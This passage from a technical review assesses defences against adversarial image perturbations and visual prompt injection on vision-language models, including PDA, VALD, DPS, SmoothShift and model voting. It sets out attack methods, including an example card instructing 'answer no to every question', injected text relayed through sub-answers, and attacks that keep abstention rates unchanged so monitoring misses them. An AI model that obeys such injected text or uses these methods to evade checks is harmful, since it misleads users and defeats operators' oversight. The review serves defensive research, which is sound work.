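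The rows aren't directly comparable. The clean score in the first row is about ten points higher than in the others, which again suggests that the questions or marking differed. Malik and colleagues also trained their own version of LLaVA. Like Chen and colleagues, they drew 500 images at random, but probably not the same ones.

Dividing each attacked score by its clean score removes some of these differences. At 2/255, the undefended model kept 52% of its clean accuracy in Xu and colleagues' test, 48% in Chen and colleagues' and 4% in Schlarmann and colleagues'. At 4/255, it kept 49%, 40% and 0%, respectively. Xu and colleagues' attack on PDA was therefore about as strong as Chen and colleagues' attack at 2/255, weaker at 4/255, and far weaker than Schlarmann and colleagues' at both.

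The two rows from Malik and colleagues give the cleanest comparison, because they use the same model, dataset and budget of 8/255 and differ only in the attack. A single run reduced accuracy to 26.3%, and the ensemble reduced it to zero. The way VQA-v2 scores answers helps to explain the difference. Ten people answered each question, and a model earns credit for matching enough of them. If some people described the dish as "soup" and others as "noodles", an attack that makes "soup" less likely may just push the model to "noodles", which still scores. The ensemble avoids this by attacking several accepted answers in turn.

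Attacking several answers can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues did that too and still left accuracy at 36.3%. Schlarmann and colleagues also used more precise arithmetic in the last round and attacks that steered the model towards a specific wrong answer, so one or both of these may explain why accuracy fell close to zero. Chen and colleagues' attack still left accuracy at 13.9% with a budget of 32/255, eight times the budget at which Schlarmann and colleagues reached zero. On other datasets, Chen and colleagues found that more steps and finer step sizes made their attack stronger.

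Newer models don't seem to be harder to attack. Under Chen and colleagues' protocol at 2/255, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on VQA-v2 fell from 80.4% to 22.2%, and InternVL3.5-4B's fell from 75.8% to 39.3%. The attack used to test the versions of PDA that need less computation left undefended Ovis2 at 88.0%. Differences in the models' robustness may explain some of this gap, but we can't learn much about a defence from a test with so few errors.

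One defence that works on the text has already failed against a stronger attack. Earlier researchers reported that changing the prompt made VLMs more robust, but they tested this with a single APGD run. Malik and colleagues retested four such changes with the stronger ensemble attack. Two warned the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial, and two put random characters or sentences before the question. On captioning, all four gave ordinary LLaVA only marginal gains. PDA changes the text far more and asks for different facts, so it may do better, but it hasn't been tested against the same attack.

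The prompt changes helped more when the model had a robust image encoder, so PDA is worth testing with a retrained encoder, especially as the encoders alone lose much of their protection under strong attacks. In Malik and colleagues' tests at 8/255, LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 35.7% on VQA-v2 under the single attack run and 19.1% under the ensemble of attacks.

### What JPEG compression reveals

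Xu and colleagues also compared PDA with two simple ways of altering the image before the VLM receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and random augmentation makes small random changes. These are the accuracies under plain PGD at 2/255.

| Defence | VQA-v2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| JPEG | 68% | 51% |
| Random augmentation | 70% | 55% |
| PDA | 75% | 57% |
| JPEG and PDA | 77% | 61% |
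| Random augmentation and PDA | 80% | 67% |

On VQA-v2, JPEG compression gained 23 points and random augmentation gained 25, compared with 30 for PDA. Neither needs a helper or extra questions. On ImageNet-D, random augmentation came within two points of PDA. The table doesn't include their accuracy on clean images, which these methods can lower, so PDA may still offer a better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images.

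These gains show that much of the attack's effect depended on fine pixel patterns that an ordinary image operation disrupts. Chen and colleagues similarly found that shifting attacked images by a few pixels often restored the right answer. An attacker who doesn't expect the image to change has no reason to look for a perturbation that survives the change.

JPEG compression has a known weakness as a defence. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018 relied on JPEG compression and similar operations, and they defeated it by including those operations in the attack. JPEG compression still scores 68% on the test where PDA scores 75%, so PDA's score is poor evidence of security.

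PDA doesn't change the image, so the gains don't show that it works in the same way as JPEG. The two do seem to correct many of the same answers, because JPEG adds 23 points on its own but only 2 on top of PDA. However, PDA scores only 87% even on clean images, which limited how much JPEG could add. Random augmentation added 5 points to PDA on VQA-v2 and 10 on ImageNet-D, so it may be worth combining image and text defences. An adaptive attack on the combination would have to average over the image changes as well as the questions.

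### A more convincing test

The first attack to try moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image, which requires no knowledge of the questions. This is essentially the search that FARE runs during training. It must start from a small random perturbation, because the gradient is zero when δ is zero. The attack is computed on the encoder alone, so the text stages don't complicate it, and it takes far less computation than EOT. Query-agnostic attacks of this general kind spoiled most open-ended answers in the QAVA experiments. None of the attacks in PDA's published tests was designed to spoil the whole encoding in this way.

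The second attack should aim at the complete system and at a particular wrong verdict. The tester generates many sub-questions in advance with the published prompts and decides which replies would support the false answer. For wheat noodles passed off as rice noodles, only the reply about texture has to be false. The attack then minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\,s_{k,j}),\,\tilde a_{k,j}\big)$$

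where *s*<sub>k,j</sub> is the *j*th sub-question from the *k*th sampled paraphrase and *ã*<sub>k,j</sub> is the reply the attacker wants. Gradients have to pass only through the VLM, because the attacker has already worked out which replies will persuade the helper. It isn't necessary to control all 15 replies either, since changing three of the five short answers decides the vote.

After the search, the tester runs the real system, including the helper and the vote, on the altered image with paraphrases that were not used in the search. Otherwise the result shows only that the attack works on the questions used in the search.

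If a tester repeats an attack on a random defence and keeps the worst result, the measured error rate rises even though the attack is no better. For example, if PDA gives a wrong answer on 30% of runs for some image, at least one of three runs will be wrong 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing one random configuration of their defence for each image and keeping it for all five runs of the attack. In real use, though, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly does get several chances, so a test could report both the single-run and worst-of-three error rates.

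Their adaptive test is a useful model in other ways. They used exact gradients wherever their defence allowed and an approximation for the one step that didn't. Accuracy generally kept falling as they increased the number of EOT samples, although it stayed above that of the undefended model. One would expect this from a working attack, and the trend gives readers some idea of what a larger attack might do.

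For PDA, the tester would increase the number of steps and samples until adding more of either made no difference, and raise the budget until the undefended model scored close to zero. At a large enough budget, the attacker could replace the soup with a picture of something else, so PDA should fail too, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

The same images should go through several simpler systems as well:

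- **The undefended VLM**, on clean and attacked images, to show how much damage the attack does.
- **The VLM with JPEG compression or random augmentation**, attacked with knowledge of that step, to show whether PDA improves on a simple alternative.
- **Fifteen paraphrases with no decomposition**, to separate the effect of the sub-questions from that of asking more often.
- **PDA with a plain grey image**, to show how many questions the VLM and helper can answer by guessing.

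The tester should also count the wrong answers on each image, since average accuracy doesn't show whether errors occur together on the same image. The next table is an invented example for 1,000 images, each with one yes-or-no question. The system collects five short answers, returns a verdict if at least four agree, and otherwise abstains. The three middle columns sort the images by how many of the five answers are wrong.

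| Images | Direct answer right | 0–1 wrong: right verdict | 2–3 wrong: abstains | 4–5 wrong: wrong verdict | Coverage | Errors among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 860 | 830 | 110 | 60 | 89% | 7% |
| Attack on the direct answer | 450 | 600 | 280 | 120 | 72% | 17% |
| Attack on the encoding | 400 | 250 | 350 | 400 | 65% | 62% |
| Attack on the whole system | 300 | 90 | 120 | 790 | 88% | 90% |

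The cross-check works well in the second row, where the direct answer would have been wrong 550 times, while the system gives 120 wrong verdicts and abstains 280 times. If a paper reported no results beyond this row, the defence would look successful.

That row can also show how strongly the errors are related. If each of the five answers were wrong 28% of the time, independently of the others, at least four would be wrong on about 24 images. The table shows 120, so a common cause is already producing most of the wrong verdicts.

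The attack on the encoding makes many answers wrong without coordinating them. Coverage drops from 89% to 65%, which could warn an operator who receives many altered images. The attack on the whole system makes the answers support the same false account. It produces 790 wrong verdicts, but coverage is 88%, almost the same as on clean images, so an operator who monitored only the abstention rate would not notice the attack.

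## Is it better to compare questions, versions of the image, or models?

A system can look for disagreement between answers by changing the question, the image or the model. A new question leaves the altered pixels in place, so it helps only if the attack hasn't also corrupted the model's answer to it. Cropping, blurring or compressing the image disturbs the perturbation, which may stop working because the attacker tuned it to exact pixel values. A second VLM receives the same altered pixels but has different weights, so it may not share the first model's weakness.

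The best choice also depends on the kind of attack. If a card beside the soup reads "answer no to every question", a VLM can still read it after the image is lightly blurred or the question is reworded, and so can a second VLM. Cropping out the card removes the attack.

### Comparing transformed copies

*VALD* credits SmoothVLM, a defence from *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), with introducing the comparison of several image versions to VLMs. SmoothVLM asks the same question about randomly masked copies of the image and returns a reply from the largest group that agrees. This means paying for every copy even when nobody has tampered with the image. Kadvil and colleagues designed VALD to avoid most of that cost:

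1. The system makes ten copies of the image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression.
2. The VLM's encoder processes the copies in one batch. If their vectors are similar enough to the original's, the system returns the VLM's ordinary answer.
3. Otherwise, the VLM responds to the same prompt for the original and each copy, giving 11 replies.
4. A small text model turns the replies into vectors. If the replies are close in meaning, the system returns the one for the original image.
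5. If they diverge, a larger language model reads all 11 replies, without the image, and writes one answer. It keeps details that recur and drops those that appear only once or twice.

An image passes the early check in step 2 if

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{sim}\big(z(x),\,z(T_k(x))\big)\ge\tau$$

Here *z* gives the encoder's vectors, *T*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*th transformation, and *K* is 10. Kadvil and colleagues use only clean images to set the threshold τ, choosing it so that about 95% of them pass. The threshold therefore isn't fitted to a particular attack.

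In tests on 1,000 COCO photographs with three VLMs, the two checks together passed 93–96% of clean images and flagged 91–99.9% of altered ones. Most of the altered images they missed had barely changed the caption. Running the full procedure on every image gave almost the same scores under attack, which supports this.

When attacks are rare, many of the flags are false alarms. If 95% of images are clean, only about 57% of the flagged ones have been altered. False alarms do little to VALD except slow it down, because combining the replies doesn't harm clean captions. A system that instead abstained on every flagged image would give no answer for 4–7% of clean images.

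The next table shows how closely the captions matched human-written ones, with and without VALD. The attacks used a budget of 16/255. MF-ii and MixAttack use the weights of the vision encoder, while M-Attack is a black-box attack.

| VLM | Clean, no defence | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.268 → 0.716 | 0.440 → 0.701 | 0.360 → 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.703 | 0.217 → 0.706 | 0.305 → 0.709 | 0.261 → 0.655 |
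| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.723 | 0.534 → 0.711 | 0.565 → 0.704 | 0.484 → 0.689 |

VALD recovered most of the lost score in every case. With VALD, MiniGPT-v2 scored slightly higher under two attacks than it did on clean images without a defence. Combining 11 captions probably explains this, since it raised the model's score on clean images to 0.726 when Kadvil and colleagues applied it to every image. The scores measure whether a caption has the right general meaning, so they don't show how well VALD would recover the answer to a question about a detail such as noodle texture.

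Most of the recovery comes from transforming the image. When Kadvil and colleagues gave SmoothVLM the same kinds of transformation, it scored only 0.01 to 0.03 below VALD. The language model that writes the final caption therefore adds a little accuracy, and the early check mainly saves time.

An attacker can prepare for a transformation, as M-Attack does by including cropping in its search for a perturbation. A defence that used only crops left LLaVA's score at 0.359, no better than having no defence, while blur alone raised it to 0.707. VALD's mixture scored 0.673. Including crops probably lowered its score here, but a mixture is safer when the defender doesn't know which transformations the attacker has prepared for.

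The number of copies also matters more under M-Attack. LLaVA's score was 0.398 with two copies, 0.673 with ten and 0.640 with twelve. Under MF-ii, two copies already gave 0.689. Comparing many versions is therefore most useful when the perturbation survives some of the transformations.

A perturbation that survived all the image transformations could get past the checks and also make the final answer wrong. The encoder would give the transformed copies nearly the same wrong vectors as the original, and VALD would accept the image as clean. Kadvil and colleagues didn't test an attack optimised over the whole mixture of transformations.

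False agreement can occur without such an attack. After Kadvil and colleagues added heavy noise to a photograph of two motorcycles, the VLM reported three for most of the transformed copies. The final caption also described three, because the rule favours whatever most replies contain.

Captioning took 1.8 seconds per image without VALD. With VALD, it took 1.9 seconds when the image passed the early check and 22.9 seconds when the full procedure ran. VALD averaged 3.8 seconds per image when 95% of images were clean and 12.8 seconds when half were. Running SmoothVLM on every image took 52.7 seconds per image.

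### Using parts of the image to correct the whole

*Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DPS, a method that makes three crops of the image and asks the VLM to describe each one and answer the question from it. DPS then shows the VLM the full image again, together with these answers, and asks it to re-analyse the image and give a final answer.

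DPS relies on a model being more easily swayed by hints when its image has been attacked. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a false hint didn't change the VLM's answer about a clean image. When the image contained a perturbation meant to suggest a horse, the hint "There is a bird" made the VLM describe a bird. A correct answer from a crop could therefore correct an attacked model while doing little harm on clean images. For the same reason, a wrong answer from a crop could cause the attacked model to make a new mistake.

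Zhou and colleagues tested DPS on images that had already fooled the undefended model, so the attack success rate started at 100%. For images meant to mislead, DPS lowered the average rate to 31% on Qwen-VL-Plus and 39% on both GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The best competing method left it between 74% and 78%. When they included attacks meant to elicit harmful output, the average reduction was 76.3%. DPS needs about five calls per image. A version with an added safety check scored 1 to 2.5 points lower on MM-Vet, a test of general ability on clean images.

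Most of the misleading images contained text, such as a handwritten label for the wrong object or a sentence naming the wrong breed above a photograph of a pet. Cropping is well suited to removing such text. According to the paper's appendix, one of the three crops is made by asking GPT-4o-Mini to find the text in the image and keep the rest, so part of the defence targets the kind of attack used in the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that DPS may fail when cropping doesn't remove the attack.

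A pixel perturbation usually covers the whole image, so every crop contains part of it. Chen and colleagues tested DPS and their own defence, SmoothShift, against such perturbations. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, with altered images generated by APGD at 2/255.

| VLM | Clean: none | Clean: DPS | Clean: SmoothShift | Attacked: none | Attacked: DPS | Attacked: SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
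| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.4% | 70.7% | 75.7% | 36.3% | 35.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 27.3% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 74.8% | 39.3% | 34.5% | 72.6% |

DPS helped only Qwen3.5 under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they say they used the recommended settings for each defence.

The size of the models may explain part of the difference from Zhou and colleagues' results. In DPS, the VLM has to weigh answers about fragments against what it perceives in the full image, which is hard for a small model. Kadvil and colleagues left DPS out of their comparison because it relies on stronger models. The loss on clean images also suggests that the answers about fragments distracted these VLMs.

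Another possible cause is DPS's last step, which gives the VLM the attacked image again, whereas VALD's final model receives only text. In Kadvil and colleagues' tests, light crops alone restored LLaVA's captions under MF-ii, so some of the answers from DPS's crops may have been right until the VLM saw the full image again and changed them. But DPS uses much smaller crops, and APGD is a different attack from MF-ii. Scoring the crop answers separately would show whether the errors begin there or in the last step.

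### Changing the image without comparing anything

SmoothShift applies a randomly chosen smoothing filter and a randomly chosen geometric change to the image, then sends this single modified version to the VLM with one question. This requires no extra model calls.

Smoothing averages nearby pixels, which weakens a finely tuned pattern. The geometric change is a small rotation, a change of scale, or a shift that wraps pixels from one edge to the opposite edge. This works because the encoder cuts the image into square patches. LLaVA-1.5's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a three-pixel shift changes which pixels share a patch, while a 14-pixel shift moves whole patches without changing their contents.

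Chen and colleagues found that most small shifts weakened the attack considerably, but shifts of 14 or 28 pixels helped much less. The perturbations therefore seem to depend on how pixels line up within each patch. On VQAv2, against a 2/255 attack, LLaVA scored 68.8% with the geometric change alone, 62.3% with smoothing alone and 71.7% with both.

SmoothShift reduces accuracy more when the question depends on fine detail. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, LLaVA's clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 48.6% to 45.8%, compared with 0.7 points on VQAv2. SmoothShift also gave less protection against larger perturbations. On VQAv2, defended LLaVA scored 61.3% against perturbations of 16/255 and 46.8% against 32/255, still well above the 17.3% and 13.9% it scored undefended.

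Those attacks targeted the undefended model. Chen and colleagues' adaptive test on TextVQA, using BPDA and EOT, partly got around SmoothShift. At 2/255, accuracy was between the undefended model's 14.9% and the 43.8% SmoothShift scored against the attack unaware of the defence. At 4/255, it was between 10.9% and 42.4%. The undefended scores may be too high, so beating them is a modest achievement.

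Chen and colleagues also prepared attack images for one known shift and tested them with others. The attacks were generally weaker when the shifts didn't match. Choosing the shift at random therefore gives some protection, though an attacker can use EOT to average over the possible shifts.

SmoothShift's drawback is that it gives no warning. If the VLM still identifies the altered bowl as rice noodle soup, SmoothShift returns that answer, whereas comparing it with the answers for other copies might have revealed a conflict.

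### Do different models make different mistakes?

DeCC's text-only reasoner still depends on sub-answers from the VLM being tested. A second VLM would answer from the image itself, but it is less useful the more often both models fail on the same images.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared the scores of 17 VLMs from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, on unaltered images. On VQAv2, the average correlation between two models' per-question scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Some of this correlation probably comes from ambiguous questions or disputed reference answers, which lower every model's score.

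To convert correlation into a number of independent voters, Bugaud splits the variation in the models' scores into separate patterns and calculates

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of variation that the *i*th pattern explains. If 17 patterns each explained the same share, the result would be 17. On VQAv2, one pattern explained 58%, and the result was 2.9. Across all three datasets, the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

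A simpler formula, which Bugaud also uses, estimates that *n* equally correlated voters are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation *r* of 0.53, three models from different families are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, and an unlimited number to only 1.9. The two formulas measure slightly different things, but both imply that extra models soon stop helping.

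The voting results show the same limit:

| Dataset | Best single model | Majority vote of 17 | Best answer from any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 86.29% | 86.25% | 95.06% |
| TextVQA | 82.88% | 85.67% | 94.18% |
| GQA | 64.25% | 63.72% | 83.39% |

Voting helped on TextVQA but not on the other two datasets. The right answer was often among the answers given, as the last column shows, but majority voting failed to select it. A classifier that Bugaud trained on labelled examples raised GQA accuracy to 66.47%, using information such as how many families supported each answer.

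Correlation shows how often models fail together, but a cross-check also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models do this on multiple-choice text questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models shared a company or architecture.

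The pattern was even stronger for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a system that answers only when two VLMs agree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.53, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures. They would agree on about 80% of questions, and 9% of the agreed answers would be wrong. If their errors were independent and they chose randomly among three wrong options, they would agree on 65% of questions, and 2% of the agreed answers would be wrong. Even with correlated errors, adding the second model cuts the error rate on answered questions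 from 20% to about 9%, but the check is much weaker than it would be with independent errors. The 60% figure comes from text models, so it may not hold for VLMs.

Results for VLMs also vary between tests. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors on MMMU's college-level questions are highly correlated between models with the same architecture, but not between models with different architectures. Models that are guessing on hard questions will often make different mistakes, which could explain part of the contrast with Bugaud's results. Choosing models from different families is sensible whichever result holds.

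However, VLMs with different encoders can still make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer while making little use of the image. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is. If the language models in all three VLMs are biased towards the same answer, changing the encoder won't expose the mistake.

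### Altered images that fool several models

An attacker can make models fail together by choosing a perturbation that transfers between them. The QAVA images lost much of their effect when shown to LLaVA, but other attacks can transfer better. In Kadvil and colleagues' tests, M-Attack lowered the caption scores of LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL, though Qwen3-VL's fell the least.

A targeted attack like this is especially dangerous for a cross-check because, if it pushes two VLMs towards the same false description, their agreement will make that description look reliable. Kadvil and colleagues report average scores for each model, which don't show how often two VLMs gave the same false caption for an image.

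A closed commercial model may be harder to attack, but using one as a cross-check isn't automatically safe. *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing* (2026) notes that AttackVLM, an early transfer attack, worked well between open models but had limited effect on closed ones. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports improved attacks on Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

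### Choosing a comparison

Against pixel perturbations, changing the image currently has the best evidence relative to the compute it needs. SmoothShift needs the least compute, while VALD adds a check for conflict. New questions can still help, since PDA with random augmentation did better than either alone in Xu and colleagues' tests. A second VLM makes most sense when it comes from another family and the attacker is unlikely to have prepared for both models.

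The table counts only the work needed beyond one ordinary VLM call. "Replies only" means that the user doesn't need access to a model's weights or internal vectors.

| Method | What varies | Extra work per image | Access needed | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | questions | 14 VLM calls and at least 11 helper calls | replies only | EOT over paraphrases and sub-questions |
| DeCC | questions and reasoner | sub-questions, then one or two rounds of reasoning | replies only | none |
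| SmoothVLM | masked copies of the image | about 10 VLM calls | replies only | adaptive patch attacks |
| VALD | transformed copies of the image | encoder check; if flagged, 10 VLM calls and usually one language-model call | encoder vectors | M-Attack, which prepares for cropping |
| DPS | crops of the image | about 4 VLM calls | replies only | APGD against the undefended VLM |
| SmoothShift | one modified image, no comparison | image processing only | control of the input image | BPDA with EOT |
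| Vote between VLMs | model | one call per added VLM | replies only | none in Bugaud's tests |

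## What new weaknesses do the extra steps create?

A direct answer depends on one model and one prompt. PDA adds a question-writing helper, 15 replies, a summarising stage and a final vote, and an attacker may find one of these easier to influence than the original answer. Few researchers have attacked complete decomposition systems, so much of the evidence comes from related ones, such as groups of language models that debate an answer. In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers have shown the problem in a system that splits its question into sub-questions.

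| Part | What can go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | An altered image steers the choice of questions | Inferred from how the systems work |
| Sub-answers | A perturbation makes many sub-answers support a false result | Demonstrated on automated judges |
| Sub-answers | Text in the image reaches the aggregator as an instruction | Inferred from VLMs and from debating models |
| Aggregator | A few bad messages sway a language model | Inferred from debating models |
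| Abstention | An attacker forces the system to refuse or escalate | Inferred from an agent that reads sensors |
| Cost | Induced disagreement triggers extra computation | Inferred from running times |
| Privacy | More services receive the user's data | Follows from the design |

### A decomposer that sees the image

DeCC's decomposer receives both the image and the question, and its prompt asks for short questions about useful visual clues. If a perturbation makes the soup look like a plate of seafood, the decomposer may ask which shellfish are visible, but not about noodles. The VLM could then answer every sub-question correctly, and the reasoners would still lack the facts they need.

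A second round of questions can compound errors from the first. The decomposer receives the image again along with the first sub-answers, and Yang and colleagues include a warning in the prompt that these may conflict or lack detail. The warning doesn't identify which answer is wrong, so the new questions may follow up on a false one.

PDA's helper avoids this in question answering because it never sees the image, but its questions are less relevant as a result. It can't know that steam hides half the bowl or that a menu beside the bowl names the dish, so it may ask about noodles nobody can see and miss the easiest clue. Xu and colleagues don't compare PDA with a version whose helper sees the image, so we don't know how much relevance is lost.

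In captioning, the helper works from a short caption and a more detailed one, and its prompt forbids it to introduce specific objects that neither caption mentions. This stops the helper from inventing things, but if an attack makes the model describe a toilet as a telephone in both captions, the helper can't ask about a toilet by name. The prompt partly compensates by requiring a question about the main object's appearance, which Xu and colleagues intend to catch this kind of confusion.

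Blind questions are also easier to predict, because an attacker can generate similar ones without the image.

A system could combine the two designs by always asking a few questions written without access to the image and letting a model that has access to it add more. If the two sets led to different verdicts, that would be a reason to distrust both. Using a different encoder for the decomposer would also help, provided the perturbation didn't transfer to it.

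### Instructions that travel through the sub-answers

A card reading "answer no to every question" beside the soup can do harm at two points. The VLM may obey it when answering a sub-question. The VLM may also copy the words into a sub-answer, which the system pastes into the aggregator's prompt, and the aggregator may mistake them for part of its own instructions. This can happen even if the aggregator is text-only, because it still receives whatever the VLM writes about the image.

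*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) gives evidence for the first step. Balakrishnan and Mendapara tested four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude, on instructions shown as images in twelve font sizes and under ten transformations. They also measured the distance between the vectors for the image and the instruction. The attack succeeded more often when this distance was small, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Squaring the correlations shows that distance accounts for roughly 50% to 86% of the variation in success. Success also depends on whether the VLM can read the text and whether it refuses to comply.

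A VLM may read text that a person would miss. Ding, Xia and colleagues combined a faint text overlay with a pixel perturbation and reported that the attack outperformed earlier methods on several closed models (*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). The attack in *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) places instructions inside natural photographs, where VLMs read them as legitimate prompts. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading text still worked after it was printed and rephotographed. These results concern VLMs in general, not systems that use sub-questions.

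*MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for language models that debate an answer, covers something close to the second step. In three of its six attack families, one model reads injected text in a file, a database or a tool description, and can pass it to the other models by repeating it in a reply. An aggregator that reads a VLM's sub-answers is exposed in the same way.

PDA's published prompt gives the helper the sub-answers as ordinary text, with nothing to mark them as untrusted. How much damage a copied instruction could do depends on the version:

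- **Full PDA** summarises each group of three sub-answers separately and then counts the results, so the instruction would have to change three of the five. The card is in the image every time the VLM looks at it, so this may not be much of an obstacle.
- **PDA-RDA** puts all five answers and their written reasons into one prompt. A single copied instruction could therefore affect the final answer, and the reasons leave plenty of room for one.
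- **PDA-PV** counts the VLM's answers in code, so there is no language model at this stage to instruct.

Fixed answer formats limit what a VLM can pass on. For "Is liquid broth present?", a program can accept "yes", "no" or "unclear" and discard anything else. PDA's helper already sets a reply format for each sub-question. In the soup example, only the colour question allows a free phrase, which a list of colours could replace. The program has to enforce the format, because a VLM that follows the instructions on the card may ignore a request for a one-word answer.

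Some answers can't be chosen from a fixed list. If the user asks for the text on a sign, the system needs the sign's exact words and should treat them as data. It can keep them in a separate field and copy them into the final answer without passing them through a language model. If the aggregator has to read them, the prompt can mark the field as untrusted and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. This protection is weaker because the model may still obey the text.

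None of these measures can correct a false answer that is in the right format. If the VLM follows the text on the card and answers "no" to every sub-question, each "no" passes the check. Removing the text from the image or asking opposite questions would help more in that case.

### Attacks on judges that ask sub-questions

The most direct evidence about attacks on sub-answers comes from VLMs used as automated judges. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tried to raise the scores these judges give to images. Some judges rate how well an image matches a written description, and others rate its safety. Three of them, DSG, TIFA and CLUE, split the description or safety policy into sub-questions and combine the results.

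The attacker knew the description and the judging procedure but could change only the image, by at most 8/255. The main attack, MGSIA, generates yes-or-no questions from the description and looks for a perturbation that makes the VLM answer "yes". It also pushes the VLM's internal state towards the states that high-scoring images produce. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 750 images, before and after the attack. "Deductions removed" is the share of the points missing before the attack that the attack restored.

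| Judge | What it asks | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Deductions removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Deductions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | one yes-or-no question | 63.0 → 98.6 | 96% | 75.4 → 89.0 | 55% |
| DSG | yes-or-no sub-questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 85% | 82.4 → 96.6 | 81% |
| TIFA | yes-or-no and multiple-choice sub-questions | 84.8 → 94.0 | 60% | 87.8 → 96.6 | 72% |
| VIEScore | one written rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 7% | 82.0 → 93.2 | 62% |

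Decomposition gave no consistent protection. With LLaVA, the two decomposed judges, DSG and TIFA, lost a smaller share of their deductions than the judge based on a single yes-or-no question, but with Qwen they lost a larger share. MGSIA had a particular advantage against DSG because it used questions from DSG's own question generator. TIFA is a fairer test, and the attack still removed most of TIFA's deductions.

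Sub-questions gave the attacker a better target than the overall score. When Wang, Pang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce the top score, "100.0", DSG's average fell by 0.4 points and TIFA's rose by 1.4. When they aimed for "yes" on the sub-questions instead, DSG's average rose by 10.6 points and TIFA's by 9.1. They attribute the difference to a single word being easier to force than a longer reply. Short answers keep copied instructions from reaching the aggregator, but they may also make pixel attacks easier.

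Questions where "no" is the favourable answer can expose a model that says "yes" to everything, and PDA's prompt asks for some negative questions. But they may miss an attack that changes what the model perceives, as MGSIA did. One of the safety judges asks whether an image contains harmful content, so "yes" lowers the score. MGSIA had optimised for "yes" to questions about a harmless scene, yet it raised this judge's average from 46.5 to 86.2 with Qwen, so it did more than make the model agreeable.

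CLUE, the decomposed safety judge, was tested on 750 unsafe images, with higher scores meaning safer. With Qwen, the attack raised the average score from 81.8 to 98.7, though CLUE was already a poor filter because it rated unsafe images so highly before the attack. With LLaVA, the attack raised the average only from 59.6 to 60.6, less than ordinary blurring did.

The study also tested visible text by laying a translucent copy of the description over the image. This raised LLaVA's score by 7.9 points on VQAScore but by only about one point on DSG and TIFA. With Qwen, all three scores rose by less than one point. Specific sub-questions may have made LLaVA less dependent on the overlay, though its DSG and TIFA scores also had less room to rise. Because the text described a scene and gave no instructions, the test measures whether VLMs accept text in an image as evidence but doesn't measure whether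 they follow commands placed there.

The attack transferred well to a larger model from the same family. Images prepared on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen raised DSG's average by 5.6 points when the 32-billion-parameter version was the judge. With GPT-5 judges, none of which used sub-questions, the gains were between 0.02 and 0.7 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues count these gains as a success, but they would hardly matter in practice.

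Changing the attacked images lowered their inflated scores, but cropping helped much less when the attacker had planned for such changes. Random cropping lowered Qwen's average VQAScore on attacked images from 89.0 to 79.9, compared with 75.4 for unattacked images. When the attack search included such changes, the cropped images scored 87.8. Blurring lowered the attacked images' score to 84.9, but in another test it lowered the score of unattacked images to 67.4. If the blur was equally strong in both tests, the attack still added more than 17 points to the score of blurred images.

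### Language model or fixed rule

DSG and TIFA essentially average their sub-scores, so MGSIA raised their results without having to influence an aggregator. A fixed rule like this can't follow an instruction hidden in a reply, but it counts false replies the same as true ones.

A language model can discount a reply that doesn't fit the others, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. Even without an instruction to follow, a weak helper model can override good answers, as Llama did with Ovis2's answers in PDA's tests.

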